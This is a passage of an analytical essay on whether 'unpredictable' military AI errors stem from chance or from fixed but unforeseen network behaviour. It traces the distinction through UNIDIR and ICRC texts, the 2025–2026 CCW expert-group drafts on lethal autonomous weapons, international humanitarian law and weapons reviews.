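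Specialists have recognised the problem since at least 2020. UNIDIR's *Mystery Machines* (2020), which announced a study of military AI, acknowledged "significant ambiguity" about what it means for an intelligent system to be predictable. The study, Holland Michel's *The Black Box, Unlocked* (2020), begins with the ordinary sense, that AI should "do what we expect it to do", and then divides the concept in two. Technical predictability concerns how consistently the system itself performs, while operational predictability concerns whether its users can anticipate what it will do in a particular place.

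Holland Michel illustrates the difference with a drone that maps a network of tunnels. The drone may be technically predictable and exceptionally reliable, but its users cannot know what it will do in the tunnels because they do not know what is inside. He therefore attributes some "inherent operational unpredictability" to every autonomous system. ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* takes a similar view of all weapons that initiate attacks themselves.

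In the tunnel drone example, the function f is well understood but the input x is unknown, and a commander needs to know about that kind of doubt. But this division does not separate chance from ignorance of f. One network may give different answers to the same picture, and another may consistently give a wrong answer that nobody foresaw. Both would apparently count as technically unpredictable, although an engineer would fix them differently.

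According to a summary of the study, its first recommendation is a common taxonomy, and it also recommends standard metrics for grading predictability (*UNIDIR New Report on the Predictability and Understandability in Military AI*). A taxonomy could easily include the missing distinction, but a single grade would hide it again, much as the 62.5 per cent figure hides the differences among the driving systems.

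Other umbrella terms are even broader. *Through a Glass, Darkly*, a paper on transparency in military AI, notes that participants in the debate use "transparency" for explainability, understandability, predictability and reliability, among other things. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* applies "predictability" to anything from one system's response to one user up to the direction of the whole field over several years. The breadth of the everyday word is the explanation with the most direct support, because people who work on the subject have remarked on it.

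Agreement between the texts is weaker evidence than it looks, because some of them come from the same small community, where a habit of speech can spread without each author arriving at it independently. UNIDIR thanks Wallach for taking part in the April 2016 expert meeting that contributed to its paper, and the paper quotes one of his books. Holland Michel's study is also a UNIDIR publication.

### Authors who keep them apart

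A few authors define their terms more precisely. In *Artificial Intelligence for National Security*, Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues (2022) explain that the predictability problem is about whether anyone can foresee an outcome when they deploy a system, not whether the outcome follows logically from how the system works. They add that a system with no errors in its design or development may still produce "formally correct (but unwanted)" outcomes.

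The bus fits this description, since the network calculates correctly and its report of a tank is still unwanted. Taddeo and colleagues therefore describe the problem of a frozen network without referring to chance. Their definition does not exclude chance, though, because nobody can foresee the result of a random draw either. It makes clear that a predictable mechanism is not enough for a predictable outcome, but readers cannot use it to determine whether a given system is unpredictable because of chance or because nobody can foresee the result of a fixed calculation.

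The difference matters again when they propose remedies. They borrow a rule from safety engineering that users should reduce a risk to a level as low as reasonably practicable, but what is practicable depends on the cause of the risk. Fixing the order in which a processor adds numbers can stop outputs from varying, but it does not help in the bus case, where someone has to anticipate buses.

The Australian defence scientist Reid is the most explicit. In the notes to his 2016 slides, *Unpredictable Outcomes in Unstructured Environments*, he writes, "Deterministic systems can be unpredictable and non-deterministic systems can be predictable." He calls a system deterministic if it moves from one state to the next without any arbitrary choice. Many people, he says, confuse this with the belief that every event has a cause and that enough knowledge of laws and history would therefore reveal the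 future. He rejects that inference because even fully deterministic systems are in general unpredictable.

For the first half of his sentence Reid relies on chaos, in which minute differences grow until a forecast is useless. The second half is true of many everyday systems, and sensor noise provides an example. With the noisy sensor, the one-unit network reports a 5.3 m object as a tank in about 84 per cent of looks, and nobody can say what the next look will bring. Over 10,000 independent looks, however, the expected number of "tank" reports is about 8,413, with a standard deviation of

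√(10,000 × 0.8413 × 0.1587) ≈ 37.

The total will almost certainly lie between 8,300 and 8,530. The network's response to a photograph of an unfamiliar vehicle may be much harder to predict, even though it involves no chance.

Reid finds the distinction in the work of Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war. On Reid's reading, Clausewitz recognised two kinds of unpredictability, one from interaction and friction and the other from chance. If that is right, using a single word for both loses a distinction that military theorists had long before computers existed.

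The slides need some adaptation before they apply to a targeting network, because chaos requires a process with many steps, such as a flight. A classifier that examines one picture gives small differences no time to grow. Reid also argues that, contrary to common belief, more data gives more information about a system only under very restrictive conditions, and this point applies directly to a targeting network. In Young's hidden-bit example, for instance, more data does not give more information.

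### Does a commander need two words?

A defender of the single term can argue that the distinction matters to engineers but not in the field. A commander deciding whether to launch a drone wants to know how likely it is to attack the wrong vehicle. If the chance is 5 per cent, then on this view it doesn't matter to the commander whether the errors come from noise or from pictures that the network always gets wrong.

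Two lines of argument in the literature support this reply, although both address other questions. Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, asks how much soldiers need to understand about the AI they use. He argues that for simpler autonomous weapons, a soldier needs to know when the weapon will work and when it won't, but not why. Training with the weapon provides that knowledge without turning every user into a designer or repairman. He compares more opaque systems to animals in combat roles. A handler can learn to work with a dog and anticipate what it will do without being able to explain how its brain produces the behaviour.

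*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) similarly treats the relevant question as one about when commanders must take greater care, rather than about the technology itself. A commander who does not know what a weapon will do has reason to take care, whatever the cause of the uncertainty.

The reply is right about a single decision. Suppose two drones each have a 5 per cent error rate in scenes like those they will meet. One has a software fault that reverses the correct report at random in one look out of twenty. The other has a frozen network that always misreads the same 5 per cent of scenes. A commander who launches either drone once, knowing nothing else about the scene, faces the same chance of a wrong report. Whether that chance is acceptable then depends on the target and the people near it, not on the engineer's distinction.

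The difference between the two starts to matter once someone has seen a result. The table gives the chance that the next report will be wrong if the frozen network receives the same picture each time.

| What the commander knows about the scene | Random fault | Frozen network |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5% | 5% |
| The last report on it was wrong | 5% | 100% |
| The last report on it was right | 5% | 0% |

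Real pictures are never quite identical, so a real network's figures will be less extreme. But a commander who thinks an error was bad luck may send the same drone back to the same checkpoint, while one who knows the error is systematic will keep it away until someone repairs the network.

The two drones also differ when they are moved to a new area. The random fault reverses one report in twenty in any town, but the frozen network's 5 per cent error rate holds only for traffic like that in its test. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* argues that reliability assessments should guide how a weapon is used in context rather than give a single verdict on it. That is good advice for both drones, but it matters much more for the frozen network.

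Wood's argument has the same problem. It is enough to know when a weapon will and won't work, but a crew lacks that knowledge when the inputs are novel. A dog handler gains it by watching the dog in many situations. The crew of a new drone may have seen it only among cars and tanks, and that experience doesn't let them predict how it will respond to the bus. Wood does require that the human can reliably predict the system, so the objection is less to his principle than to the assumption that a crew can always meet it.

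A commander has no time to investigate such things during an attack, and doesn't need to. The staff can often find out afterwards with very little work. Suppose an investigator thinks it equally likely that an error came from the random fault or from a fixed response, and runs the recorded picture again. A fixed response would repeat the error for certain, and the random fault would do so with a probability of 5 per cent. If the error comes back, the odds become

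1 / 0.05 = 20 to 1

in favour of a fixed response. A second repetition makes them 400 to 1.

A warning to the crew that launches the drone has to be short and cover every cause of doubt, so using "unpredictable" for both does little harm there. It can do a lot of harm in a contract or test plan. A buyer who takes the word to mean "random" may ask the supplier to prove that the network gives the same output on a thousand repeat runs. The one-unit network would pass that test even though it misidentified a picture of a bus as a tank on every run.

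## What legal rules require of weapons whose behaviour cannot be anticipated

A buyer can define "unpredictable" in a contract, but the armed forces that use the weapon must also obey international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs the conduct of armed conflict. IHL's rules concern who and what a weapon hits. They apply to a drone with a frozen network in the same way as to an artillery shell, with no special rule for randomness or neural networks.

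### Two tests for an indiscriminate weapon

IHL prohibits weapons that are indiscriminate by nature. A weapon is indiscriminate if its users cannot direct it at a specific military objective, such as a tank or a radar station. One example is a rocket so inaccurate that its crew can only aim at a whole city. A weapon is also indiscriminate if its users cannot limit its effects as the law requires. A contagious disease is indiscriminate in this way because nobody can stop it from spreading to civilians, even if it is released inside an enemy barracks.

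The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper first published in October 2025, distinguishes the ban on indiscriminate weapons from the ban on indiscriminate attacks. The first concerns a weapon's design, and a weapon passes only if people can use it lawfully in all normal or expected circumstances. The second concerns how a weapon is used on a particular occasion, so a soldier who fires an accurate rifle blindly into a crowd violates it even though the rifle is lawful.

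The ability to direct an autonomous weapon depends partly on its target profile, the general description that the weapon compares with its sensor readings. According to the ICRC, the profile has to fit the legal definition of a military objective. The developers of the one-unit network intended it to identify tanks, but the profile it applies is "longer than 5 m", which includes buses. A lawyer who knew the formula would see this at once. Nobody can state the profile that a large image network applies, so the lawyer has to judge it from tests.

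Two further rules apply to each attack. The rule of proportionality prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. The rule on precautions requires commanders to take feasible steps to avoid or reduce that harm. Both rules require commanders to forecast the harm, and the ICRC says they must do so when they activate the weapon, since no human intervenes afterwards. A commander who launches a drone at 10:00 must therefore allow for a bus that arrives at 10:40, if its arrival is reasonably foreseeable at launch. The ICRC considers such a forecast possible only under strict limits on the weapon and its surroundings.

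### The Red Cross proposal

The ICRC wants a treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons whose functioning and effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain. It compares using such a weapon to blind firing.

The body of the paper does not support exempting frozen networks from the ban. It mainly addresses the problem of opacity, which can prevent both the lawyer who reviews a weapon and the soldier who uses it from anticipating its behaviour. A frozen network with 138 million weights is also opaque, though learning makes the problem worse. The paper's summary can mislead readers on this point because, like older policy texts, it uses the example of machine learning that changes how a weapon functions after activation.

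The proposal's wording also varies. The summary refers to weapons that cannot be sufficiently "understood, predicted or explained", while the recommendation in the body has "and" instead of "or". Read literally, the two versions cover different weapons. Suppose nobody predicted that the drone would attack a bus, but investigators can explain the error afterwards. The "and" version covers the drone because one of the three conditions is missing, but the "or" version arguably does not, since it could mean only weapons that meet none of the three. The ICRC probably intends the wider ban, but treaty drafters would have to choose between the versions and define "sufficiently", for which the paper gives no threshold.

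The ICRC judges swarms more harshly. It writes that nobody can know absolutely how a complex swarm will perform, and that any prediction has to rest on probability distributions tied to the expected surroundings. It finds it difficult to accept that a commander could reasonably anticipate the effects. The problem seems to be that a distribution measured in one place may not hold in another. The use of probability can't itself make a weapon unlawful, because artillery crews have relied on probability distributions for generations.

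### What states drafted in Geneva

States discuss these weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 parties and makes decisions by consensus. From 2024 to 2026 a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) drafted elements of a possible instrument on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), without settling whether the instrument would be legally binding.

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* of 18 December 2025 addresses foresight and learning in separate clauses. One prohibits using a system whose effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" to the extent that IHL requires in the circumstances. Another says that states "should" ensure that a system cannot significantly modify its mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning".

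Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, reports that the chair presented revisions of the text to observers in January. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a new rolling text from June and a draft final report from July. According to the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the July draft still prohibited effects that cannot be anticipated and limited, and it added requirements of predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability.

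Delegations disagreed about these four terms during the final week of talks. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records their statements in unofficial transcripts made by speech-recognition software. The United Kingdom said that "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" have no distinct legal meaning, although technical documents use them widely. It took "traceable" to mean that people can reconstruct a system's data and decision logic, and wanted the text to refer only to explainability. Australia saw a difficulty in using terms with separate technical meanings. Together with Singapore and Japan, it supported a qualifier such as "adequately" or "sufficiently". Mexico, Peru, Spain and Panama wanted to keep the terms, and Ukraine defended predictability and reliability as common sense.

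In a joint statement, Utrecht University and the Asia Pacific Institute for Law and Security proposed a way to avoid the dispute. They argued that predictability is not a separate requirement of IHL, but that precautions and proportionality both presuppose that someone can foresee an attack's effects. They concluded that the prohibition on effects that cannot be anticipated already covers predictability. They proposed spreading the substance of the four terms across the text and having states keep operational logs so that they could review how a weapon functioned.

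This reading would also remove an ambiguity that the delegations did not discuss. An engineer may call a frozen network predictable because it gives the same output for the same input, but "anticipated effects" can only mean effects that a person foresees.

On 3 September the chair circulated another draft. According to the United Nations transcript for that day, he had added text clarifying what the disputed concepts mean and require in this context, and had deleted a paragraph on manufacturing and acquiring unlawful systems. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the deletion. The United States said its main remaining concern was that the text should state existing legal principles accurately and make clear which other statements were not law.

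The group adopted its final report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, by consensus on 4 September. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), an AFP report, said on 6 September that the agreed text was not yet public. Its wording cannot be inferred from the drafts. At a preparatory meeting the following week, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute.

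The chair's summary at that meeting only outlines the content. It mentions prohibitions, human judgement and control, and a requirement that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of LAWS in different circumstances. It doesn't mention predictability or real-time learning, so it doesn't show what happened to those clauses.

According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye on the last day listed paragraph 32 among the paragraphs that impose firm obligations. In July, paragraph 32 was the prohibition on effects that cannot be anticipated. Türkiye also said that paragraph 36(d) does not rule out autonomous functions within mission parameters that a human has authorised. Both clauses therefore probably survived in some form until a few hours before adoption. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the report creates no new legal obligations.

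### A two-year mandate

The CCW's Review Conference considered the report in November 2026 and ended on the 21st without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. States agreed on a two-year process to develop an instrument, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). A group of experts will also recommend the instrument's legal form, which could still be a binding protocol.

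Most states wanted a legally binding instrument. The campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 in favour at the conference's mid-point (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The United States and Russia opposed a binding agreement, according to the Swiss broadcaster RTS, cited in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), relaying the Guardian, attributes the failure of the talks to Russia alone. At the preparatory meeting in September, Russia had said that it saw no convincing arguments for additional restrictions, and Türkiye had said that the experts' work should not become a step towards a binding instrument.

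The ICRC regretted the outcome and repeated its call for a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons. Until states agree on new binding rules, general IHL and each state's own policies apply.

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon reissued in January 2023. It still requires tests to show that these weapons function as anticipated in realistic conditions against adversaries who adapt. It also requires new tests if a system's operating state changes, for instance through machine learning. It does not apply to unguided munitions such as ordinary shells.

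### A shell, a frozen classifier and a network that keeps learning

Take a gun whose shells scatter around the aim point with a standard deviation of 30 m in each direction. The chance that a shell lands more than r metres from the aim point is

P = e^(−r² / (2 × 30²)).

Suppose the fragments are dangerous up to 50 m away and a village lies 150 m from the target. A shell can endanger the village only if it misses by more than 100 m, which happens in about 0.4 per cent of shots. The true risk is lower still, because most of those misses go in other directions. If the village is 200 m away, the limit falls to one in 270,000. (Real scatter is usually greater along the line of fire than across it, and a faulty charge can cause a miss that the formula leaves out.)

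Nobody can predict exactly where the next shell will land, but the commander can calculate the risk to the village before firing and reduce it by using fewer rounds or choosing another target. The shell is not an indiscriminate weapon under either test, although firing it at a tank parked between two houses might still be unlawful.

If a drone with the one-unit network correctly identifies all 300 cars and tanks in a test, we can be 95 per cent confident that its error rate is at most about 1 per cent, but only where all the vehicles resemble those in the test. Outside the bus station, where 40 per cent of the vehicles are buses, that limit rises to 40.6 per cent. A commander who doesn't know how many unfamiliar vehicles are in the area has no useful limit. An area the army has closed to civilian traffic may contain almost no unfamiliar vehicles, so the drone's effects there may be about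 as easy to anticipate as the shell's. Because the December prohibition refers to the circumstances of use, it could allow the drone in the closed area and prohibit it at the bus station, even though the network's weights are the same.

"Anticipated and limited" is most naturally read as requiring both, so automatic limits alone do not satisfy it. For example, a drone with one warhead that can attack only within a set square kilometre, for one hour, can destroy only what that warhead reaches there. Its effects are limited, but nobody has anticipated whether it will hit a tank or a bus.

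The network that keeps learning lowers its dividing line by 0.1 m with every confirmed tank. After eleven confirmations the line is at 3.9 m, and the drone starts to report 4 m cars as tanks. A forecast made at launch can therefore become outdated during the mission. But if the software never lets the line fall below 4.5 m, engineers can prove before launch that the drone will not report a 4 m car, however many tanks the operator confirms, as long as the sensor is accurate. It will still report the bus, but so will the frozen version. Predictability here depends on whether anyone has limited how much the network can change, and the ICRC's example does not mention such limits.

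The December clause on real-time learning has a different gap. It covers changes to "mission parameters" but does not define the term. A nearby clause mentions the types of targets, duration, geographical scope and number of engagements. If these are the parameters, a shift in the dividing line from 5.0 to 4.7 m may not count as a change, because the permitted target is still "tanks", even though the drone will now attack a 4.8 m van it would have ignored. A frozen network complies fully with the clause because it does not learn during use, but it can still attack every bus.

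| Rule | Shell with known scatter | Frozen classifier, unfamiliar vehicles | Network that learns in the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users can direct it at a military objective | Yes, at a suitable distance from civilians | Doubtful unless they know what is in the area | Doubtful, and the answer may change during the mission |
| Users can limit its effects | Yes, by distance and number of rounds | Partly, by area, time and number of strikes | Partly, by the same means and by a limit on learning |
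| ICRC's proposed ban | Does not apply, because the shell selects no target | Applies if users cannot sufficiently foresee the effects | The ICRC's own example, though a limit on learning could matter |
| December draft: effects anticipated and limited | Does not apply, but general IHL does | Depends on where the army uses it | Depends on the place and on how far the network can change |
| December draft: real-time learning | Does not apply | Satisfied | Possibly breached, but only as a "should" |
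| July draft: predictability | Does not apply | Satisfied if it means repeatable outputs, not if it means foreseeable ones | Doubtful in both senses, unless someone tracks and limits the changes |
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Does not apply | Requires realistic testing | Also requires new testing after a change |

### Whether the law should separate chance from ignorance

The differences between the shell and the classifier are a reasonable argument for separate legal rules. A commander who knows a shell's scatter can estimate the expected harm and compare it with the military advantage, as proportionality requires. A commander who doesn't know that the classifier can mistake a bus for a target can't estimate the harm from that error. The precautions also differ. Aiming farther from a village protects it from stray shells, but a bus is at risk anywhere in the drone's search area, so the commander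 has to find out which vehicles use the road or keep the drone away from it.

Because a frozen network tends to repeat its errors, one attack on a bus makes another attack on a similar bus reasonably foreseeable for every drone with the same weights. By contrast, a shell that lands long does not make the next one more likely to do so, provided nothing is wrong with the gun. A commander who knows of the network's first strike can hardly call the second an accident that nobody could have anticipated. Armies therefore have a legal reason to share reports of such errors quickly with every unit that uses the same network.

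The argument for a single rule starts from the people on the bus, whom the law protects in the same way whether a random fault or a fixed calculation causes the strike. The existing rules concern the effects of an attack and what its planners could reasonably foresee. The December draft states that IHL applies "regardless of the technology used", and the ICRC likewise calls the existing rules technology neutral. (The chair later removed the reference to technology from the draft, on the ground that some rules apply only to specific weapons.)

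A rule based on the cause of an error would also be easy to evade. If weapons that behave randomly faced a stricter test, a supplier could fix the order in which the network adds numbers, switch off sampling and certify the network as deterministic, without making civilians any safer. Courts would also have to decide how much of the weapon to examine, since a weapon with a deterministic network can still behave randomly if its sensor is noisy.

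Whether uncertainty comes from chance or from ignorance also doesn't determine how well a commander can assess it. The random scatter of a new gun is hard to assess if nobody has test-fired it, while ignorance about a collision-avoidance network can have firm limits if engineers have proved what it will advise over a whole range of inputs. For the decision to attack, it matters more whether someone has established a limit on the error that holds in the place of use. "Anticipated and limited" already comes close to this, so the prohibition probably doesn't need to mention randomness.

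The distinction between random and deterministic failure fits better in the rules on evidence. A supplier who claims a random failure rate should show repeated trials under the same conditions, while one who claims that a frozen network is safe should show test results from varied scenes and explain why those scenes resemble the area of use. If the law required only "testing" or "reliability", either supplier could submit the wrong kind of evidence.

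### What a weapons review can certify about fixed weights

Lawyers usually examine this evidence before a weapon enters service. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, requires its parties to determine whether using a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Türkiye is among the states that have not joined. Ukraine told the Geneva talks that some states outside the protocol have effective review procedures, while some parties have none.

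Frozen weights make part of a reviewer's job easier. The reviewer can record the type of chip and a digital fingerprint of the weights and compiled software, and the army can later check that every drone carries the same version. The test results then remain evidence about the version in use. If a network learns in the field, the tests describe only the version tested, unless the review covers every version the network could become. A reviewer can also certify the automatic limits on area and time, and any mathematical proof about the network, within the proof's assumptions.

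The reviewer can approve a network for a particular use but cannot certify, even if its weights are fixed, that it will recognise tanks everywhere, because tests cover only a sample of scenes. The ICRC notes that armed forces typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where no civilians are present. The reviewer might approve a network for attacks on warships in a closed sea area and state that the review did not cover its use in ports or fishing grounds.

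The wording on tests therefore matters a great deal for frozen networks, perhaps more than the word "predictable". According to the ICRC, the July draft called for testing in "realistic and variable operational environments". The chair's text had changed by the September talks. Australia asked for "realistic" to be restored. The Utrecht statement warned that without "variable" the clause would allow tests in a narrow range of surroundings, and suggested "representative and anticipated" as an alternative. Tests on a thousand scenes from one summer might count as realistic, but they would not be representative of a winter campaign.

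Reviewers also need to know when a modified weapon requires another review. The December draft called for a review of modifications with a "significant impact" on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its anticipated effects. The United Kingdom preferred "material" because it was the more familiar standard in legal reviews, and the chair adopted that word in September. Retraining would often meet this standard. It is harder to say whether converting the network to whole-number arithmetic would. The reviewer can run the old and new versions on the same recorded pictures, but matching results on those pictures don't prove that the versions would agree on all others.

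A clause about modifications also does not cover a change of place. If an army moves the drone from the country road to the bus station, the share of vehicles it misidentifies rises from 2 to 40 per cent. Nobody has modified the weapon, so the clause would not require a new review. A reviewer can guard against this by approving the drone only for stated surroundings, so that using it at the bus station would need separate approval.
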